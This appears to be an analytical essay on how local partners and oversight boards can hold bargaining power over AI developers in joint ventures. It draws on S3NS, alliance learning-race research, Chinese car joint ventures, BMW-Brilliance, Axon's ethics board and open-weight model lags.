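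The Huawei case supports using inspection to learn about a supplier. Few boards have published such blunt criticism of a company that paid for the inspectors. The case is weak evidence that inspection alone makes a supplier change, although Huawei might have done even less without it.

### S3NS: updates in quarantine

The French defence and electronics group Thales controls the cloud company S3NS, in which Google has a minority stake. S3NS sells a version of Google's cloud services from data centres in France, which its own staff operate. Google writes the software, but S3NS has the servers, and it quarantines and inspects each update before running it on the machines that serve customers. France's cybersecurity agency approved the service under its strictest cloud standard in December 2025.

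Whether approval must come before deployment matters more here than who owns the shares. Microsoft could give Indian users access to GPT-4 before the safety board had answered. Google can't deploy an update at S3NS in the same way, provided the quarantine works as described, because someone at S3NS has to install it first. If S3NS doesn't respond, the update stays uninstalled, which suits a board that is slow or short of information.

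In the earlier invented example, the board stopped 36% of harmful versions, partly because the developer did not always consult or obey it. If the telephone company ran the servers and its staff followed the board's decisions, the board would review every version and every refusal would hold, so it would stop 50% of harmful versions. The other half would get through because the members did not recognise the harm, so such a checkpoint makes good tests more valuable.

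The arrangement has weaknesses. S3NS looks for security problems, but a language model can pass a security check and still give slanted or useless answers, so the telephone company would also have to run its rural tests during the quarantine. If the company's managers were impatient for a version that the board had refused, its technicians might install it anyway. With local servers, the board relies on the telephone company to obey it instead of the developer. There also seems to be no public example of S3NS refusing an update that Google wanted it to install, so the strength of its position in an open dispute is unknown.

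### Blocking a change and living with the refusal

The third premise is correct about servers, but it applies to either party. If the local partner runs the servers, the developer can't go ahead after a refusal. The other kinds of custody give less immediate power, and all except writing the updates leave the local partner dependent on whoever writes them.

| What the local partner has | Can it block a change? | Can it see a change? | What happens when it needs the next update |
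|---|---|---|---|
| A usable copy of the weights | Only if callers reach that copy | Yes, by comparing the copy with the version in service | The copy falls behind |
| The servers | Yes, by not installing the new version | It knows that a new version has arrived, but must test it to learn what it does | Each refusal grows more expensive |
| The intellectual property in the local version | Only through a court or the threat of one | No | It may keep using the old version, but nobody has to repair it unless a contract says so |
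| The writing of updates | Yes, if the servers take updates from nobody else | Yes, though its own changes can surprise it | It depends on its own engineers |
| Only a right to inspect | No | In part | The supplier can change the product faster than inspectors can examine it |

If the developer has encrypted the copy of the weights and kept the key, the telephone company can store the copy but not run it, so the contract's terms on release keys matter.

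Dependence on updates puts a time limit on even the strongest refusal. Suppose the developer's new version would mishear h more rural calls a month than the current one, but would also correct other faults that spoil b calls a month. Suppose too that every later version keeps the disputed change, and that each month without updates costs callers a further g calls a month in missed improvements. After t months, refusing still helps callers as long as

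h > b + g × t

so the refusal stops helping after (h − b) / g months. If h is 500, b is 200 and g is 100, that is three months. After six months, the refusal has cost callers as much as it saved them, and the developer only has to wait. An urgent security flaw could bring the limit forward to the same afternoon.

The limit changes if the developer has to supply repairs separately from changes in behaviour. Then b might be zero and g might fall to 25, and the telephone company could hold out for 20 months. Separate repairs would also help with Markey's security patch, since a small repair is quicker to check than a whole new version. Separating repairs is harder with language models than with ordinary software, because one training run can alter many behaviours at once and nobody can remove only the changes they dislike.

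The telephone company could remove the limit by writing its own updates, but it would need a usable copy of the weights, a licence to alter them and engineers who knew how. The founding agreement can provide the weights and the licence as soon as both sides sign it. The engineers would have to learn the work, most likely from the developer.

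## Learning races and shifting bargaining power

The telephone company's engineers learn how to train a model, while the developer's staff learn the dialects, the customers and the regulator's habits. According to the sceptic's fourth premise, this exchange favours the developer, because the local partner loses leverage as the developer learns.

Management researchers call a partnership a learning race when each side tries to acquire the other's knowledge first so that it needs the other less. The side that finishes first gains bargaining power because it can threaten to manage alone. The idea goes back largely to Gary Hamel's *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances* (1991), a detailed study of nine alliances. Hamel concluded that partners are not equally good at learning. An agreement that is balanced when two companies sign it can therefore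 become one that only one of them still needs a few years later.

Later writers turned this into advice to learn as much as possible from a partner while revealing as little as possible of one's own work. *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2020) gives the example of Nypro, a plastics moulder that was working with Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, on moulds for disposable contact lenses. The two needed to solve problems together, but Nypro's senior managers opposed merging the engineering teams. Much of Nypro's technology consisted of unpatented trade secrets, and Vistakon's engineers might have taken them to Nypro's competitors. Vistakon might also have developed another way of making lenses, or used its knowledge of Nypro's manufacturing to bargain down the price.

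The worry about price matters most for an oversight board, because Vistakon could have used its new bargaining power without leaving. Similarly, a developer that could manage without the telephone company might stay in the speech venture but stop giving way to its board.

### Private and common benefits

Some partnerships give their members more reason to race than others. In *The dynamics of learning alliances*, Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998) argued that competition is most severe when a company's private benefits are high relative to its common benefits. A company earns private benefits alone, by picking up its partner's skills and using them in business unrelated to the alliance. Common benefits come from business in the alliance's own field that uses what both partners have learned.

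Suppose the developer's share of the speech venture's income, a common benefit, is $200,000 a month. The developer also learns things about the language that it can use in unrelated products, and this private benefit is worth $250,000 a month for the first year. After that it has little left to learn. Its engineers cost $300,000 a month throughout.

During the first year the developer gains $150,000 a month by cooperating. From the thirteenth month, when it has finished learning, it loses $100,000 a month, so it moves its best engineers to other work. If the telephone company needs two years to learn fine-tuning, its engineers are only halfway through at that point. But if the developer's share of the income were $350,000, it would still gain $50,000 a month after the first year and have a reason to stay. A high ratio of private to common benefits is a warning sign, but here the developer's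 decision depends on whether the common benefits alone cover the cost of cooperating.

The size of each partner's other business also matters. Kapmeier's *Dynamics of Common Learning in Learning Alliances* explains "relative scope", a term from Khanna and his co-authors, as the overlap between the alliance's markets and all the markets in which a partner operates. The speech venture covers much of the telephone company's market but a tiny part of the developer's, so the developer can use what it learns in far more markets outside the venture. The founders could reduce this difference by widening the venture's scope. Khanna's *The Scope of Alliances* (1998) argues that the choice of scope affects which benefits the partners receive. For example, if people across the border speak the same dialect, the founding agreement could include that market, and the developer would have to share income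 it might otherwise have earned alone.

A partner that has finished learning may also become secretive. Kapmeier's *Common and Private Goals in Learning Alliances* presents a computer model of two companies whose scientists work together. One feedback loop in the model is titled "When we know enough for ourselves we don't tell them anything anymore". Once one company's scientists stop sharing information, the other company's scientists do the same, and its managers lose trust and begin to withdraw staff. Kapmeier cites a real alliance in which an Indian company withdrew a considerable share of its resources. Its American partner withdrew a similar amount, and the alliance ended soon afterwards.

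The telephone company could respond in the same way by sending fewer recordings, but this would hurt the developer only if it still wanted them. The timing in the example above is also unrealistic, because no manager at the developer would know that learning had ended in the twelfth month. In *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances* (2000), Andrew Inkpen objected that Khanna and his co-authors relied on simple economic models and so failed to reflect how managers run alliances.

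### How a venture outgrows its bargain

Inkpen and Beamish (1997), in *Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures*, gave the sceptic's fourth premise its clearest academic form. They call a venture unstable when the partners' relationship changes in a major way that at least one of them considers unplanned and premature. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

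1. A foreign company enters a country without knowing it well, so it needs a local partner.
2. Through the venture, it acquires the local knowledge it lacked.
3. Once it knows enough, it no longer depends on the partner for that knowledge, and bargaining power shifts towards it.
4. The original bargain is now obsolete, and the venture becomes unstable.

The argument also works in reverse, since a local partner that masters the technology no longer needs the foreign partner. Inkpen and Beamish concentrated on the foreign partner's learning because they thought it was especially relevant to instability. Their article proposes a theory, so it helps explain why ventures break down but doesn't show how often learning is the reason.

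The third step requires the foreign partner to learn enough to remove a dependency, but some dependencies don't come from a lack of knowledge. For example, learning about the telephone company's licence does not give the developer a licence of its own.

In the four American-Chinese ventures that Yan and Gray compared, the Chinese staff learned a good deal over the years, but the American parents stayed ahead. They kept supplying new designs and held key know-how at headquarters, where the venture's staff were not exposed to it. The Chinese managers were therefore learning about products that their partner was already preparing to replace. An AI developer could easily do the same by training new base models (the general models from which fine-tuning starts) at home and sending the venture only the finished weights, or only access to them.

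### Whether companies really race

In the 1980s and 1990s, many Americans suspected that Japanese companies routinely used joint ventures to extract knowledge. Hennart, Roehl and Zietlow (1999) tested this "Trojan horse" theory in *'Trojan horse' or 'Workhorse'?*. They assembled what they describe as a full set of data on Japanese companies with joint ventures in the United States and tracked the ventures over time. The Japanese partners did not act as the theory predicted.

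This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that every foreign partner plans to leave once it has what it needs. It is weaker evidence about bargaining power, because a Japanese company that had learned a lot might have stayed and won better terms, and those terms could easily be absent from a history of which ventures survived. The American partners were also companies in a rich country with strong courts, so they were probably harder to exploit than the telephone company would be.

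Arora and colleagues note that several other studies also found few companies that intended to race, even though many alliances aim at learning. They also repeat Inkpen's objection that it is unclear why a partner would enter a race if everyone can see that it is likely to lose. Their own model, which develops this point, assumes that no contract can force the partners to share knowledge or commit them in advance to finishing the project together.

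Suppose the speech venture would produce an assistant worth $10 million if the developer and the telephone company each spent $2 million sharing what they know. After sharing, the developer's outside option, the best it could do by leaving, is to earn $7 million from what it has learned. The telephone company would have nothing if it left. Staying together is therefore worth $3 million more than separating. If they split that evenly, the developer gets $8.5 million and the telephone company gets $1.5 million, which is less than the $2 million it spent. A telephone company that foresees this keeps its best recordings to itself, and neither side gets the assistant.

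Suppose the developer finds a believable way to limit its learning, so that its outside option is worth only $5 million. Staying together is then worth $5 million more than separating, and an even split of that gain gives the developer $7.5 million in total and the telephone company $2.5 million. Both make a profit. The developer gains by learning less, because otherwise the telephone company would not have shared anything.

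Arora and colleagues think this may explain why companies such as Intel, Toyota and Cisco appear to have set up internal barriers that limit what they learn from partners. They also mention Toyota's willingness to teach its production methods to General Motors, a competitor. An AI developer could keep the telephone company's recordings on separate machines and bar its other product teams from using them. The barrier has to be in place before the recordings arrive, and the telephone company needs some way to check it.

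This protection works only if a party thinks about bargaining before it shares everything. A telephone company that shared everything first would have spent $2 million to get $1.5 million, and the sceptic's premise would describe its position well.

A developer's other partners can affect how much a partner shares. If the national broadcaster could take over the telephone company's part of the work, the developer could absorb the recordings and then drop the telephone company. Arora and colleagues predict that a partner who can be replaced in this way will share less. They predict more sharing when two partners' knowledge overlaps so much that taking it from both is worth little more than taking it from one. For example, a developer with ventures in two countries that share a language would gain little extra by exploiting both, and might lose both.

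Racing can also reduce how much there is to learn. Larsson, Bengtsson and colleagues (1998), in *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma*, point out that an open partner invites exploitation, but a partner who exploits this openness damages the learning both wanted. They classify companies by how much they take in and how much they reveal. Collaborators do a lot of both. Competitors take in a lot and reveal little, while accommodators do the reverse. Compromisers do a moderate amount of both, and avoiders do neither.

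A telephone company that handed over its recordings but sent no engineers to work on the model would be accommodating. If the developer was competing, it would learn nearly everything worth learning in the venture and the telephone company almost nothing. Larsson and his co-authors expect trust, earlier dealings between the partners and a long-term outlook to help both sides learn. They compared their framework with earlier case studies and surveys, which partly supported it.

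### Chinese carmakers and their foreign partners

The Chinese car industry is a much larger test of how much a local partner can learn. For decades, foreign carmakers could produce cars in China only through a joint venture with a Chinese company, and could own no more than half of the venture. The government wanted foreign carmakers to pass technology to their Chinese partners in exchange for access to the market.

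Chinese carmakers learned little in their early joint ventures with foreign firms, because workers mostly assembled kits of imported parts. In 1994 the government banned the kits, required the ventures to set up research centres and told them to use local parts. Progress was still slow. The Shanghai carmaker SAIC formed its venture with Volkswagen in 1984 but did not launch its own brand, Roewe, until 2006.

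Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2024), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, measured what the Chinese partners learned. They used surveys of car owners from 2001 to 2014, which covered faults and driving experience for nearly all models made in China and scored 19 aspects of quality. They tested whether the partners' own cars shared the particular strengths of the joint ventures' cars. Comparing average quality would have been misleading, since the foreign companies' partners were all state-owned and might have improved at a different rate anyway. BMW's venture with the Chinese carmaker Brilliance made cars with good engines, while Toyota's venture with FAW, another Chinese carmaker, made fuel-efficient cars. If the Chinese partners were learning, Brilliance's own cars should have been relatively good on engines and FAW's on fuel efficiency.

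The researchers found this pattern, but it was modest. When a venture's car scored one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread in scores) higher on some aspect of quality, the Chinese partner's own cars in the same class scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese cars did. The researchers tested several other explanations, including nearby factories, shared customers and brand image, but none accounted for the result. The companies had also hardly traded patents. Only 27 of the industry's 10,626 patent transfers and licences came from a joint venture.

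Over the whole period, faults in the Chinese partners' cars fell by 375 per 100 vehicles. The researchers estimate that learning through ownership of the ventures accounted for 31 of these, or 8.3% of the drop. Carmakers without foreign partners also improved, from 348 faults per 100 vehicles in the first three years to 133 in 2014, while those with partners went from 485 to 123. The 8.3% excludes anything the foreign companies taught the industry as a whole, so the total benefit to China may have been much larger. In a summary for Harvard, Duarte cites the modest gains as a reason to doubt that such policies are essential to a country's long-term competitiveness.

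Sabrina Howell judged the same policy more harshly in 2018, concluding that it had backfired. Both conclusions could be true. A Chinese partner could pick up some of a foreign company's strengths and still invest too little in its own cars because it earned a comfortable income from the joint venture's cars. A telephone company that earned good money from the developer's assistant might similarly lose interest in building up its own engineers.

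Evidence from other Chinese industries is more favourable. Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2018), in *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer*, found that foreign investors chose Chinese partners that were already relatively large, productive and innovative. After allowing for this, they still found that joint ventures brought domestic benefits in productivity and technology. Judging AI ventures by their most successful local partners could therefore mislead, because those partners may have been strong before the ventures began.

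The car study also gives some clues about how a local partner learns. Workers who changed jobs accounted for about 34% of the measured learning and shared suppliers for 14%, although Bai and colleagues caution that these figures may not reflect cause and effect. Of the workers who left a joint venture for a Chinese carmaker, 27% went to the venture's own Chinese partner, about three times the share expected by chance. Learning also grew with the number of cars the venture had made, while the Chinese partner's own past production seemed to make no difference. For the telephone company, this suggests placing its engineers where the developer's staff train the model, and avoiding any clause that stops it from hiring those staff later.

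Speed is a larger problem. The similarity between partners' cars was strongest in ventures more than ten years old, and the researchers found it only in ventures formed before 2000. At GPT-4o's pace, a developer would release about 50 major updates in ten years. The telephone company's engineers would have to learn much faster than the carmakers did, or learn skills that remain useful when the model changes.

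Governments may also restrict what companies can teach their partners in a joint venture. The University of Texas at Austin's *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China* (2025) describes a simulation in which the United States restricted joint ventures in China from 1999. American consumption fell at first, because companies lost profits, but later rose, partly because American innovation increased. This result comes from a model in which joint ventures can both raise and lower innovation. But a government that believed it would have a reason to stop its AI companies from training foreign partners' engineers.

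The Chinese partners kept one advantage even as the foreign companies learned about the local market. The government limited foreign ownership to 50% until 2022, so Volkswagen could not buy a majority stake however well it knew the market. The foreign companies came to rely less on their partners for advice, but they still needed them to meet the ownership rule.

### What each side learns in the speech venture

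What follows is inference, because the older research is about factories and laboratories. In the speech venture, some of what one side contributes passes permanently to the other, which must keep going back to the contributor for the rest.

| Contribution | What the other side can keep | What it must come back for |
|---|---|---|
| The telephone company's existing recordings | What the current weights have learned from them, and any copies of the files | Permission to train a new base model on them, if the contract requires it |
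| New speech from callers | Whatever the model has already learned from it | New words, new speakers and dialects that the first recordings missed |
| Knowledge of customers and the regulator | Most of it | Advice when the rules or the officials change |
| The licence | Nothing | Continued permission to offer the service |
| The developer's current model | A copy of the weights, if the contract provides one | Repairs and new base models |
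| The developer's skill in fine-tuning | Whatever the local engineers learn by taking part | Methods that the developer does not show them |
| The developer's servers | Nothing | Every further month of service |

The recordings lose bargaining value quickly. Suppose the assistant mishears 20% of rural calls after training on 500 hours of speech, and each doubling of the hours removes a quarter of the remaining errors. The next 500 hours would lower the rate from 20% to 15%. At 4,000 hours the rate would be about 8.4%, and another 500 hours would lower it by only 0.4 percentage points. The telephone company's threat to withhold its next batch would then be worth less than a tenth of what it was at the start. These figures are invented, but diminishing returns like these are common in machine learning.

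The telephone company may not control the new speech that would seem to renew its bargaining position. Callers talk to an assistant that runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can record them itself if the law and the contract allow it, leaving the company to supply only the phone line. If the calls passed through the company's own machines first, and it chose which ones to release for training, the developer would have to keep asking the company for data.

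A new base model can also restore some of the value of old recordings. The developer can't move the old model's weights into a new model with a different design, so it has to train the new one on the language again. If the telephone company licensed its recordings for one model at a time and the developer kept no copies, the company can renegotiate for each new base model. This protection is incomplete, because the developer could use the old assistant to generate training conversations and transcripts for the new one. Native speakers might find the results stilted, but the developer might decide they were good enough.

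How quickly each partner's contribution loses value matters less than who can renew it. The developer's base model can look dated within a year, while the telephone company's recording of a farmer describing a sick goat will remain useful for as long as people talk that way. But the developer can replace its old model with a better one, and does so anyway for its customers elsewhere, whereas the telephone company can't make a recording valuable again on its own once the developer has absorbed it. The American parents in Yan and Gray's study had the same advantage as the developer because they could supply new designs.

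The local engineers may also find that tricks suited to one version of the developer's model are useless for the next. Knowing how to choose speakers, transcribe a dialect or build a fair test of rural calls should last longer, and would also work with a different developer's model. A company that wants to be less dependent on its partner should probably have its engineers learn these skills before anything specific to the partner's system.

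The licence is the telephone company's most durable source of power, because the service needs one however much the developer learns. But the company does not fully control it, since a government that wanted the assistant badly enough could license the developer directly, or another company. This weakness largely disappears when a ministry is itself the local partner, as in the UAE. Even then, a ministry that threatens to shut down the whole service over a dispute about one dialect may not be believed.

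The fourth premise is therefore about half right. It holds for recordings and market knowledge that the local partner hands over early and without conditions. It does not apply to permission, and it applies to new speech only if the developer can collect that speech itself. The Japanese ventures also suggest that a developer with an advantage will not necessarily use it. The danger is greatest for a local partner that makes its whole contribution in the first year.

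### Local partners with models of their own

Some local partners have gone beyond fine-tuning. SK Telecom, a South Korean telephone company, invested $100 million in the AI developer Anthropic in 2023, and the two agreed to adapt a model for telephone companies. SK Telecom has also developed its own series of models, A.X. It built one version by training Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on more data. At the end of 2025, it unveiled a much larger version with 519 billion weights.

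SK Telecom is the closest real counterpart to the telephone company in the speech venture, but its case doesn't show that it learned its skills from its foreign partner. It had released a Korean language model as early as 2019 and, like the Chinese companies that foreign investors preferred, seems to have been capable before the partnership began.

Abu Dhabi had also begun building models before OpenAI's arrangement with the UAE became public. Its Technology Innovation Institute released the Falcon models in 2023, and that year a G42 subsidiary helped build Jais, a model for Arabic and English. In 2025 G42 and a local university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen. G42 still went on to work with OpenAI on a tuned ChatGPT, so having its own models evidently didn't end its interest in using OpenAI's. Its own models may have helped it get better terms, but the terms are private.

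Open models such as Qwen change the learning race because they give a local partner a source of new base models besides the developer it works with. The partner still depends on the publishers of these models, who can stop releasing them. But the partner can keep the copies it already has, and its engineers can practise on them without anyone's permission.

Both examples come from rich places with many engineers. A poorer partner could start smaller, because recognising speech takes a far smaller model than answering every kind of question. OpenAI itself published the weights of a speech recognition model, Whisper, in 2022. The telephone company could fine-tune such a model on its own recordings for a fraction of the cost of a full assistant, and keep control of the part of the system that transcribes rural callers' speech. The developer would still supply the answers, but it would receive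 text instead of voices, so it would have much less chance to learn the dialect's sounds.

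## Exit of the weaker partner

A telephone company that can transcribe rural speech with its own model could still have part of an assistant if it left the developer. The sceptic's fifth premise is that leaving would still hurt the local partner more than the developer, so the developer can ignore a threat to leave.

A local partner's role can end in several ways, which put very different pressure on the developer. The telephone company could withdraw and take its recordings and licence, leaving the developer with no service to run in the country. It could instead sell its share of the venture to the developer and give up its votes. Its appointees could resign from the oversight board while the venture carried on, which would embarrass the developer without stopping it. The partner's role could also end without anyone leaving, if the developer sent fewer versions for review and the members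 stopped meeting. After a year or two, the board would exist only in the founding agreement.

### When a threat to leave works

The fifth premise compares the two sides' losses from a break-up, but neither side needs that comparison to make its decision. The telephone company compares what it would lose by leaving (L) with the harm it would suffer by accepting the decision it objects to (H). The developer compares what it would lose if the telephone company left (D) with the cost of giving way (G). A threat to leave should work when

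L < H and D > G

Suppose the assistant earns the telephone company $200,000 a month and the developer $100,000 a month. Ending the partnership without a replacement would cost the telephone company $4.8 million over two years and the developer $2.4 million, so the fifth premise is true. The developer now wants to release a version that mishears rural callers more often. Accepting this version would cost the telephone company $1.2 million in lost customers, while retraining would cost the developer $500,000. The developer would rather retrain than lose its partner. But it knows the telephone company won't give up $4.8 million to save $1.2 million, so it releases the version anyway.

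Suppose the telephone company could spend four months and $600,000 building a replacement that would earn it $180,000 a month. Leaving would cost it $800,000 in lost income during those four months, $600,000 to build the replacement and $400,000 in reduced income afterwards, for a total of $1.8 million. The developer would lose more than that, so the fifth premise is false. The threat to leave still fails because $1.8 million is more than the $1.2 million at stake. If the telephone company had built the replacement before the dispute and needed only a month to switch, leaving would cost it $660,000 and the threat would work.

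| Situation | Telephone company's loss from leaving | Harm from accepting the decision | Is the fifth premise true? | Would it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | $4.8 million | $1.2 million | Yes | No |
| Replacement built after leaving | $1.8 million | $1.2 million | No | No |
| Replacement ready beforehand | $0.66 million | $1.2 million | No | Yes |
| No replacement, but a far more harmful version | $4.8 million | $5 million | Yes | Yes |

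The last row could represent a version that fails on emergency calls. The telephone company would leave over that, even though leaving would hurt it twice as much as it would hurt the developer. A local partner with no alternative can therefore credibly threaten to leave over grave matters, but not over the ordinary disputes that take up most board meetings.

The developer should give way when p × D is greater than G, where p is its estimate of the chance that its partner would leave. In this example, that means a chance above about 21%, so a threat that is probably a bluff can still work when giving way is cheap. If retraining cost $2 million, the chance would have to be above 83%.

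Partners in other countries may complicate this. If giving way to the telephone company led four of them to win the same concession, the five concessions would cost the developer $2.5 million at $500,000 each. That is more than it stood to lose if the telephone company left, so it would let the company go. But a public departure could also frighten off customers elsewhere, which would strengthen the company's threat to leave.

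Partners can also change the contract instead of separating. Reuer and Ariño (2000), in *Governance Changes in Strategic Alliances*, mailed 189 questionnaires to Spanish companies, received 91 replies, about two-fifths of them from financial services, and analysed 80 alliances. Companies were more likely to renegotiate when the original arrangement was poorly suited to the work, when they had made investments they could not easily use elsewhere, or when their strategy had changed. The study measured whether partners renegotiated, so it can't show whether the weaker one got better terms.

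### How joint ventures end

When a joint venture ends, one partner usually buys out the other. The usual source for this is Bleeke and Ernst's *Is Your Strategic Alliance Really a Sale?* (1995), which, according to Colley (2015), found that ventures had a median life of seven years and that 80% ended in a sale to the other partner. *Managing Partner Relations in Joint Ventures*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives similar figures, with an average life of six years and 85% ending in such a sale.

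Neither percentage shows whether the weaker partner was the seller, or whether the seller wanted to leave. Some partners sell because they already have what they wanted from the venture. *Structural Stability and Reconfiguration of International Joint Ventures* (1998) points out that many ventures last a long time, so the figures don't mean that every venture will end in a sale. A local partner has more reason to worry about the price it would get. Colley notes that the other partner is likely to have the right to buy first, which can make a large stake almost impossible to sell to anyone else and allow a low offer.

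Steensma and Lyles (2000), in *Explaining IJV survival in a transitional economy*, studied international joint ventures in Hungary during its move from a planned to a market economy. They found that unequal control over management was associated with more conflict between the parents and a higher risk of failure. Unequal ownership was not associated with either. Parents had less conflict when the foreign one gave more technical support. A developer that wants its venture to last may therefore have a selfish reason to share control, though one with customers in 50 countries might not care enough about a single venture to do so. The findings are correlations, so they can't rule out that some foreign parents took over management because a venture was already in trouble.

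The later study, *The evolution and internalization of international joint ventures in a transitioning economy* (Steensma, Barden and colleagues, 2008), examined when one parent ends up owning the whole venture. An imbalance of power made this more likely only when conflict was also high, which is evidence against the idea that a weak partner will inevitably lose its place. When the foreign parent had passed on a lot of knowledge, it was the more likely buyer if the parents were in conflict, while the local parent was the more likely buyer if they got on well.

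This is a problem for an oversight board, because local members who fight over every release might bring on the takeover they fear. But in some ventures the parent may have planned the takeover before the conflict began, which would have given it little reason to avoid conflict. Both studies also concern ownership, and a local partner could keep its shares for decades without ever changing a technical decision.

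### BMW and Brilliance

BMW and the carmaker Brilliance each held half of their joint venture in China, where a 50% limit on foreign ownership had long protected Brilliance from a takeover by BMW. In April 2018 the government published a timetable for lifting such limits, under which the one on passenger cars would end in 2022, according to Caixin Global's *BMW Becomes First Foreign Carmaker to Take Control of China Joint Venture* (2018). By October BMW had announced that it would raise its stake to 75%. The change took effect on 11 February 2022, according to BMW's announcement (Ullrich, 2022, *Ad-hoc*).

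The law changed between April and October 2018, but BMW can hardly have learned much about China in that time. This suggests that the ownership limit had done more to protect Brilliance's half of the venture than anything Brilliance contributed. Brilliance could not have credibly threatened to leave, because the venture supplied most of its profit.

BMW paid €3.7 billion for a quarter of the venture, according to CGTN's *BMW pays $4.2b to take control of Chinese JV* (2022), but some analysts thought this was too little. Brilliance's shares fell 30% after the announcement. Citigroup called the deal "unfair", and the brokerage CLSA said Brilliance had to sell at a discount (Caixin Global's *Brilliance China Plunges 30% After BMW Takes Over Joint Venture* (2018)). BMW's own figures partly support this. At the price BMW paid, half the venture would have been worth €7.4 billion, but BMW expected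 to book a gain of €7 to 8 billion on the half it already owned, on top of that half's existing value in its accounts. Growth since 2018 could explain part of the difference.

About 63% of the shareholders represented at Brilliance's meeting approved the sale, according to Borgmann in *Milestone in the expansion of BMW Brilliance Automotive*. Brilliance received a large sum and kept a quarter of the venture, which runs until 2040, but it lost its equal position and therefore much of its power to refuse.

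The end of the ownership limits did not force every Chinese partner to sell. CGTN reports that Mercedes-Benz also wanted a larger share of its Chinese venture, but its partner BAIC opposed this, and Mercedes still held 49% in February 2022. The telephone company would be safer if, like BAIC, it held something the developer could obtain only with its consent than if its seats depended on a licensing rule that a minister could repeal.

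### Axon's ethics board

Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of outside academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. The board could only advise, but its members credited themselves with keeping facial recognition off Axon's products and getting a tool that collected social media data withdrawn, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

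In the spring of 2022, Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. On 2 June, soon after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced that the company would develop such drones for schools and other public places. The board had considered the drones for more than a year, but never for use in mass shootings, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Nine of the twelve members resigned, and Axon halted the project (PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone*).

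The resignations therefore seem to have achieved what the vote had not. The members gave up only an advisory role, while their departure brought Axon damaging headlines. But many other people were attacking the plan that week, so nobody can say how much of the decision was due to the board.

The pressure didn't last. In September 2022 Axon introduced a new advisory council, led by one of its own executive vice presidents, and the old board's reports disappeared from its website. In April 2023 the company said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" equipment, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. It had not shipped any Taser drones as of its 2022–2023 annual report. In November 2026 it agreed to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada, a deal worth $1.2 billion (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive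 distributor of Skydio drones to police*). The resignations also didn't keep drones with less-lethal weapons out of schools. Another company is putting drones that spray pepper and flash strobe lights into schools in three states, according to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026).

The board's earlier success on facial recognition has also weakened. In December 2025, about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could match faces against a watch list of some 7,000 people, Sentinel Colorado reported. Smith described this as early research and said the technology had become much more accurate. Barry Friedman, the ethics board's former chair, wanted Axon to disclose the evaluations behind that claim, but he now had to ask through the press instead of at a board meeting.

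### DeepMind Health's review panel

The independent panel that reviewed DeepMind Health ended much more quietly. DeepMind, a British AI company that Google bought in 2014, set up the panel in 2016 to examine its work with the National Health Service, including Streams, an app for doctors and nurses. A London hospital trust had supplied DeepMind with data on 1.6 million patients without their consent. The panel's 2018 annual report covered security, data governance and the app's usefulness to hospitals, and linked to contracts with four hospital trusts (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018).

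In June 2018, DeepMind welcomed the criticism, writing that the panel's "robust challenges make us better" (King, 2018, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*). In November, it announced that the Streams team would join Google (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018, *Scaling Streams with Google*). It said a panel focused on Britain was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. Google discussed restructuring the panel, then reportedly disbanded it in 2019. Members had already questioned their access to information and the power of their recommendations (Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*).

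Ending the panel reduced what outsiders could see. Medical Device Network reported that Google had announced no plans to set up a similar panel or to publish its health service contracts as DeepMind had done. The reorganisation went ahead, and the panel had no vote that could have delayed it.

The hospitals were in a stronger position because Google had to renegotiate their contracts. Of the six, only Yeovil District Hospital declined to transfer, saying it did not need Streams at the time (ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*). Yeovil lost little by leaving, but its exit did not stop Google from continuing with the other five. The data protection regulator also expected the measures from its audits to stay in place. A local partner that relies on a voluntary panel could lose its say whenever the developer reorganises, whereas a contract at least requires the developer to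 seek the partner's agreement again.

### Open-weight models as an outside option

Yeovil could do without the app, but the telephone company wants an assistant, so its threat to leave depends on finding another model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far models with downloadable weights trail the best publicly available closed models. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a closed model had first matched its score on a broad index of capabilities. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

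If a board meets twice a year, the average wait for a vote is three months. A telephone company that left for Kimi and accepted a three-month lag might therefore use a model at least as new as the one it would have had by staying.

Other measurements are less favourable to open models. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can train for questions they have seen. The lag also grows between releases. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind 29 days later. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. These general comparisons don't measure how well a model answers a farmer in a language with little text online. The gap there could be much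 larger, or the open model could even be ahead.

Running the model is harder than downloading it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte per weight, running it would require three terabytes of fast memory for the weights alone. The telephone company could rent access instead. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If a call used 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, a million calls a month would cost $11,000.

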